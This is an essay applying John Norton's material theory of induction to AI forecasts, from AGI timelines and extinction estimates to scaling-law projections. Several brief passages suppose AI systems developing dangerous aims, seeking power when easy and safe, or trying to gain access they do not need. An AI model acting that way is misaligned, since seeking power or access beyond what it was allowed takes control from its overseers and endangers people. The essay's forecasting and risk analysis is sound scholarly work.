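In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg. Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Legg's co-founder Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, but he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The two forecasts are compatible because a minimal system could arrive first.

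Legg's forecast covers only about thirteen months, which makes a warrant easier to find. Someone would first have to list the tasks that count. They could then measure how current models do on each, and check how often past trends on similar tasks continued for another thirteen months. If models were close to the threshold on every task and such trends had usually continued, "more likely than not" would be a reasonable conclusion. To justify 65% rather than 55% or 75%, they would need something like a frequency, such as 13 of 20 comparable forecasts having come true.

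The other estimate, about extinction, is the personal view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Responding to a colleague's resignation in September 2026, Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger considers today's models low risk but worries about future AI that repeatedly improves itself.

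One way to support such a figure is to break it into steps. If the chance of superintelligence within the decade is 60%, the chance that it has dangerous aims is 40%, and the chance that it then kills everyone is 45%, the product is 10.8%. Each factor needs its own warrant. Estimates of the returns to AI research are relevant to the first but allow a wide range of values. The second requires knowing how often training produces dangerous aims, which nobody has measured. Halving any one factor reduces the product to 5.4%.

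The missing plan means that the evidence doesn't support the prediction that superintelligence will be safe. The prediction that it will be dangerous needs separate support, such as a reason to think that training produces dangerous aims unless someone prevents it.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people take an alignment lead's "10%" as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a strong objection to the number, but it gives critics no reason to conclude the risk is small.

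Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior the company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. This would be useful evidence if senior staff know facts that others don't, and they could strengthen it by stating those facts. It would be weaker if people who worry about extinction are more likely to join such a company early and stay.

### What forecasting records add

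Forecasters' track records on AI questions are of limited help in judging Legg's forecast. Someone who has predicted benchmark scores well deserves some trust about next year's scores, but a forecast of AGI also depends on whether those scores track general ability. The median date for AGI on Metaculus has moved decades closer since 2020, which suggests that the earlier forecasts put AGI far too late. To infer that today's forecasts also put it too late, we would need to know what caused the earlier error and whether forecasters have corrected it.

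Forecasting records can hardly help with extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade and another gives it 0.1%. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the first forecaster will have given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Someone who started out undecided between them should then favour the second by only 53% to 47%, even though their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a hundred.

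Forecasters can make their views easier to test by predicting earlier events on the path to extinction. Someone who expects dangerous aims to emerge from training on long tasks could predict how often the next model will try to gain access it doesn't need. An accurate prediction would support their view of training, but not yet their estimate of the probability of extinction.

### What a forecaster can say instead

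A forecaster with no warrant for a number can suspend judgement. They should then say that the evidence is neutral, not that the event is unlikely or the chances are even. Listeners may find this unhelpful, but they learn from it that more research could change the answer, which they wouldn't learn from "50%".

If facts exclude some outcomes, the forecaster can give a range. For instance, the length of clinical trials may rule out early dates without setting a latest date. The range should include every outcome the facts do not exclude, including "never" if they do not exclude it.

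A conditional prediction is often more informative. For example, "If a capable agent has a consistent and far-reaching aim, it will tend to seek power when that is easy and safe" is well supported, even though nobody knows how likely the condition is. Such predictions are most useful when people can check the condition before the consequence occurs. A company can find out whether progress speeds up as it adds AI researchers, and can decide beforehand what it will do if that happens.

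People who have to act can also look for a choice that does well whatever happens. Suppose a company has built a system that may be dangerous, and estimates its losses like this, in arbitrary units:

| Choice | Loss if the system is safe | Loss if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release it now | 0 | 100 |
| Test it for six months first | 5 | 20 |
| Never release it | 40 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected losses are 100p, 5 + 15p and 40 − 40p. Testing has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 6% and 64%, so a manager who puts p at 10% and one who puts it at 60% can agree to test. A manager who assigns no probability can compare the worst-case losses, which are 100, 20 and 40, and will also choose testing.

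The losses in the table also need warrants, and the choice can depend heavily on them. If a dangerous system could still cause a loss of 60 after six months of testing, the best choice under the worst-case rule would be never to release the system. The managers would then do better to find out what the tests can detect than to argue about p.

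## Whether the warranting facts need further induction

A manager who asks what a safety test can detect relies on facts about the test that people learned from earlier tests. Similarly, chemists can generalise from one sample of bismuth because of what they know about elements, but they learned that by generalising from samples. If every induction needs a warranting fact, and people learn warranting facts by induction, it is hard to see how anyone could have made the first induction. Critics of the material theory think this revives an old problem about induction, which Norton believes he has dissolved.

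### Hume's problem

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. He wrote about causes and effects and how the mind passes from one belief to another, but twentieth-century philosophers turned his question into a problem about rules of inference. Norton (2013), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, takes his version from Wesley Salmon, who put it as a dilemma for anyone trying to justify the rule "some As are B, so all As are B".

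- They could try deduction. But a deductive proof would show that the conclusion is true whenever the premise is, so the conclusion would not go beyond the premise, as an inductive conclusion must.
- They could try induction, by pointing out that the rule has worked so far. But to conclude that it will go on working they have to generalise from past cases, which is the very step they were trying to justify.

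Defenders of a rule of induction can avoid circular reasoning by appealing to another rule. They might argue that the best explanation of the rule's past success is that it is a good rule, but then they have to justify inference to the best explanation. If they say that this method has passed severe tests, they have to justify trusting severe tests. Karl Popper presented the problem as an infinite regress of this kind. Philosophers know only a handful of general rules of induction, so in practice they run out of rules after a few steps.

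Using a rule to justify itself doesn't help, because bad rules can be justified the same way. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* repeats Salmon's example of a crystal gazer who looks into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and sees that it does. Igor Douven imagined a community that always infers the *worst* explanation of its evidence. Its theories constantly fail. The worst explanation of these failures is that the community's method is reliable, so the community concludes that it is.

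### Norton's way out

All these arguments start from a demand to justify a universal rule. The material theory has no universal rules, so Norton concludes that nobody can set the problem up within it. People can still ask what supports a particular warranting fact, but scientists routinely answer such questions.

The conservation of energy warrants the prediction that advanced AI will need a power supply. Norton traces some of the law's support through a popular lecture that the physicist Hermann Helmholtz gave in the winter of 1862–63. Helmholtz went through water mills, crossbows, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. In each case, when one capacity to do work disappeared, another took its place. These results rested on decades of experiments, including James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of motion produces. Later physicists added more support. For example,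 James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism entail that energy is conserved.

If someone keeps asking what supports each warranting fact, the answers come from nineteenth-century physics. Norton admits that tracing them is dull, but he thinks the dullness matters because no step requires anyone to justify induction as a whole.

### The missing first generalisation

Norton's critics can agree that today's scientists have plenty of facts to work with and still ask how the first scientists got any. Worrall (2010), in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, objects that "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere". If we trace the support for a fact back far enough, we reach particular observations. Somebody must at some point have inferred a general claim from these, and Worrall asks what warranted that inference.

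Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, gives the objection a more exact form.

1. To learn something by induction, people must already know the fact that warrants the induction.
2. Let E be everything they knew just before they first learned anything by induction. E contains their observations, whatever follows from these by deduction, and anything they can know without experience.
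3. By the first step, E must contain the warranting fact for their first induction.
4. But every warranting fact Norton gives as an example is one that people had to learn partly by induction, so E doesn't seem to contain any.
5. They could therefore never have made the first induction.

Kelly finds the material theory attractive and thinks there must be some true account of why induction is justified, but he doubts that Norton has supplied it. He also points to examples that Marc Lange collected from astronomy and ecology, in which scientists reasonably extended a regularity to new cases although they had hardly any theory about it. Kelly says many philosophers would look for the deep questions about induction in examples like these rather than in the bismuth example.

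Schurz and Thorn (2020), in *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, argue that each warranting fact must be more general than the conclusion it supports. A claim about bismuth needs a fact about elements, which needs a still more general fact, until the series reaches something like the uniformity of nature and no more general fact is left to support it.

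Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, objects instead that Norton moves between two theories. In one, a fact warrants an inference even if nobody knows the fact. Skeels replies that a formal theorist could then say that "some, therefore all" is a good rule wherever the world happens to suit it, and that scientists would still have to decide which inferences to make. In the other theory, scientists must know the warranting fact, and their beliefs support one another. Skeels grants that beliefs can do this, but not that applications of a rule can, because only things with content can support one another.

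### Provisional hypotheses

Norton replies to Skeels that he has one theory, which answers two separate questions: whether an inference is good, and how anyone can know that it is. He adds that formal theorists who rely on facts to justify their rules have become material theorists. A statement with content can also license an inference. For example, "If it rains, the match is off" says something about the match and also lets us infer from rain that the match is cancelled.

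Kelly's argument then concerns only how people come to know warranting facts. Norton first replied that E may be impossible, because understanding even "the ball is red" requires general knowledge about balls and colours. Kelly had already objected that someone can have the concepts, and can sort red things from blue ones, without knowing any generalisation learned by induction. Norton also speculated about how early humans thought, which he now regrets, since nobody has evidence about the first induction or knows whether there was one.

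His better reply describes how an inquiry can begin without a warranting fact that anyone knows.

1. Scientists who lack a warranting fact assume one. This provisional hypothesis can be far more general than anything they have observed.
2. They use it to draw conclusions from their evidence.
3. They thereby take on what Norton calls an "evidential debt", which they can pay only by finding support for the hypothesis.
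4. If they find it, the original inference was sound. If they never do, they have to concede that the inference has no warrant, and abandon it.

Supporting the hypothesis takes more inductions, which need their own warranting facts. Norton argues that in a mature science these facts can be more or less general than the hypothesis. When astronomers fit an orbit to the observed positions of Venus, they choose an ellipse because Newton's law of gravity entails that planets move in ellipses. But Newton could also infer the law from the fact that planets retrace nearly the same ellipse. Similarly, chemists explain the viscosity of water by its molecules, and Einstein used that viscosity in his 1905 argument that molecules exist.

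Norton compares such a science to a stone arch. Masons prop up the stones with wooden scaffolding, because the sides would otherwise fall before the last stone was in. Once the arch is complete, the stones hold each other in place and the masons remove the scaffolding. Norton thinks the objections of Worrall, Kelly, and Schurz and Thorn all depend on the assumption that support runs in one direction, as in a tower, where a stone can rest only on the stones below it. Worrall calls the idea of rebuilding our knowledge from the bottom up a chimera, and Norton agrees.

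### Harmful and harmless circles

If facts support one another like the stones of an arch, some chains of support will be circular. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* classifies these circles by their effect on the claims involved. Pairs of equations in which each number depends on the other illustrate these effects.

- *Contradiction.* If x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, no numbers will do. Bertrand Russell found a famous case in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself only if it isn't. In science a contradiction usually reveals a false hypothesis. Einstein assumed in 1917 that the universe is static, and cosmologists gave this up after Edwin Hubble discovered that the galaxies are receding.
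- *Indeterminacy.* If x = y + 1 and y = x − 1, endless pairs of numbers will do. The crystal gazer's circle has this fault, because a reader of tea leaves could defend a rival method in the same way. Where no evidence could ever decide, Norton concludes that people are free to settle the matter by convention, as they do with units of measurement.
- *A unique solution.* If x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1, each number still depends on the other, but only x = y = 2 will do.

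Newton's inverse-square law of gravity and the planets' elliptical orbits support each other, and only that law fits the ellipses. If gravity weakened with some other power of distance, the orbits would not close. The circularity is harmless because observations could have shown that the law and the orbits did not fit.

### How far the answer succeeds

This is a convincing reply to Schurz and Thorn. Norton points out that they wrote most of their ascending series themselves, and the examples of Venus and water show that real support doesn't have to ascend. It also answers Kelly by showing how people could make a first induction without already knowing what warrants it.

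Norton's answer would not persuade someone who doubts all induction. Passing a later check supports a hypothesis only because of some further fact. Norton can always name that fact, but it is always supported by other inductions in the same network. He thinks nothing more is needed, just as an engineer who has inspected every beam of a building and found each one secure has no reason left to doubt that the building will stand.

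The comparison is a little generous, since two incompatible networks might both seem well supported. Norton's example is the conspiracy theorist, who treats a lack of evidence for a plot as proof of a perfect cover-up. Norton expects that rival systems will eventually address the same facts and that one will prevail. The history of science supports this expectation well, but relying on that history is another induction. So Norton has shown that the material theory has no fatal regress of its own, but not that induction will keep working.

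Worrall would prefer to replace induction with a sophisticated method of proposing hypotheses and testing their consequences. Norton's use of provisional hypotheses brings him close to this. They still differ over which hypothesis a successful test supports. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2022) notes that Copernicus's astronomy predicts the same planetary positions with or without his mystical beliefs about the sun. If correct predictions were enough to support a hypothesis, they would support both versions equally. We need facts about what moves planets to conclude that the predictions support the astronomy but not the mysticism.

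*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) offers a rival solution in two steps. A *meta-inductivist* compares methods of prediction by their past success and relies on the better ones. Schurz first proves mathematically that this strategy is optimal, then argues that it favours ordinary induction, which has the best record. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, is unpersuaded by the second step, and Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, finds two more problems with it. Even if both steps work, "optimal" means only that nobody could do better with the methods available. An AI forecaster who used the optimal strategy could still predict badly if every available method were poor.

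### One chain behind an AI forecast

Norton accepts that justification in a young science may be only partial, because scientists use some hypotheses before anyone has supported them. He says that scientists therefore treat the newest results with the greatest caution. Forecasts about advanced AI depend on both old and new sciences, so their support is uneven. One example is the earlier projection that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would reach a loss of about 1.83. The table traces this projection back to the measurements.

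| Step in the inference | Fact that would warrant it | Support from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling law holds up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations | Whatever produces the law works the same way at that scale | None |
| Loss falls as a power law | Something about text or networks produces power laws | A little, from the statistics of language |
| Past runs fix the law's constants | Runs depart from the law only by unsystematic errors | Some, from general methods of curve fitting |
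| Loss on a sample of text indicates loss on similar text | Averages over many draws from one source vary little | Strong, from statistics |
| Computers worked out the loss correctly | Circuits do arithmetic reliably | Very strong, from physics and decades of computing |

The statistical step is easy to check. Suppose the loss on a single token typically differs from the average by 2, and researchers measure the loss on a million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the measured average would typically be off by 2/√1,000,000, or 0.002. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but even if the million were worth only 100,000 independent ones, the error would be about 0.006. The formula holds for tokens for the same reason it holds for polls.

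Curve fitting also has methods that do not depend on knowledge of AI, and they have already been used to correct this chain once. Besiroglu and colleagues needed no theory of how networks learn to see that the original constants fitted the data badly. But those methods assume that the errors are unsystematic, and only people who study training runs can find out whether they are.

The power law is supported partly by facts about language. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated a scaling exponent from word statistics that anyone can gather without training a model. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the law's success is also evidence for their account of how models use those statistics. This seems harmless, since the exponents measured in trained models could have disagreed with the calculation. But researchers haven't yet settled whether this explanation or Liu and Gore's is right.

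The remaining assumption, that the law will hold at a scale nobody has tried, is a provisional hypothesis in Norton's sense. At GPT-4's scale, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.90, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla, so about half of the projected fall to 1.83 lies beyond GPT-4. OpenAI has provided a small part of the evidence this hypothesis still needs by predicting GPT-4's loss across a gap in compute at least as large as the one between GPT-4 and the run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. However, it did so for only one model, whose training it controlled.

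Norton sets no deadline for finding the evidence that a provisionally assumed fact still needs. A forecaster whose readers will act before 2030 should set one. According to the formula, a run ten times the size of GPT-4's should lower the loss from 1.90 to 1.87. Developers can easily measure that difference if their samples are as accurate as in the example above. Before the run, they would need to fit the constants to their own models and text and publish the prediction. If the loss then barely fell, the forecaster would have to withdraw the projection for 2030 too.

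### Rejecting precedents without rejecting everything

Someone who thinks no earlier technology is a guide to advanced AI may still want to rely on the physics and statistics in this chain. Whether they can do so consistently depends on why they reject the precedents.

They may have a factual reason. For example, they may think that electricity spread slowly because people had to reorganise factories, and that advanced AI could do the reorganising itself. This reason is irrelevant to whether circuits do arithmetic reliably, so they can keep that step and every other step that has its own warrant.

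But if they reject precedents simply because nothing in the past closely resembles advanced AI, they have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the whole chain. Nobody has used the chips of 2030 or checked that energy is conserved in a data centre that hasn't been built. If a lack of close resemblance defeats an inference, they can't even conclude that advanced AI will need electricity.

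If followed through, this becomes doubt about induction in general, which applies to tomorrow's sunrise as much as to a forecast about AI. Norton remarks that philosophers respect such general doubt, while doubting a particular result, such as that the planets orbit the sun, seems merely quarrelsome. For a forecaster, particular doubts are the useful ones, because general doubt weakens every prediction equally and so gives no reason to expect slow progress rather than fast, or safety rather than danger.

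Doubts also differ in how much else a person would have to give up to hold them. Norton observes that people who doubt evolution must eventually question geology, the dating of rocks and the age of the universe. Someone who denied that energy is conserved in data centres would likewise have to give up much of physics. But someone who denies that the scaling law will hold up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations gives up hardly anything else, because few established facts depend on it, and can consistently accept the projection's other steps. Since the projection needs every step, a forecaster who accepts this one can't make up for its weakness by pointing to the strength of the physics and statistics.
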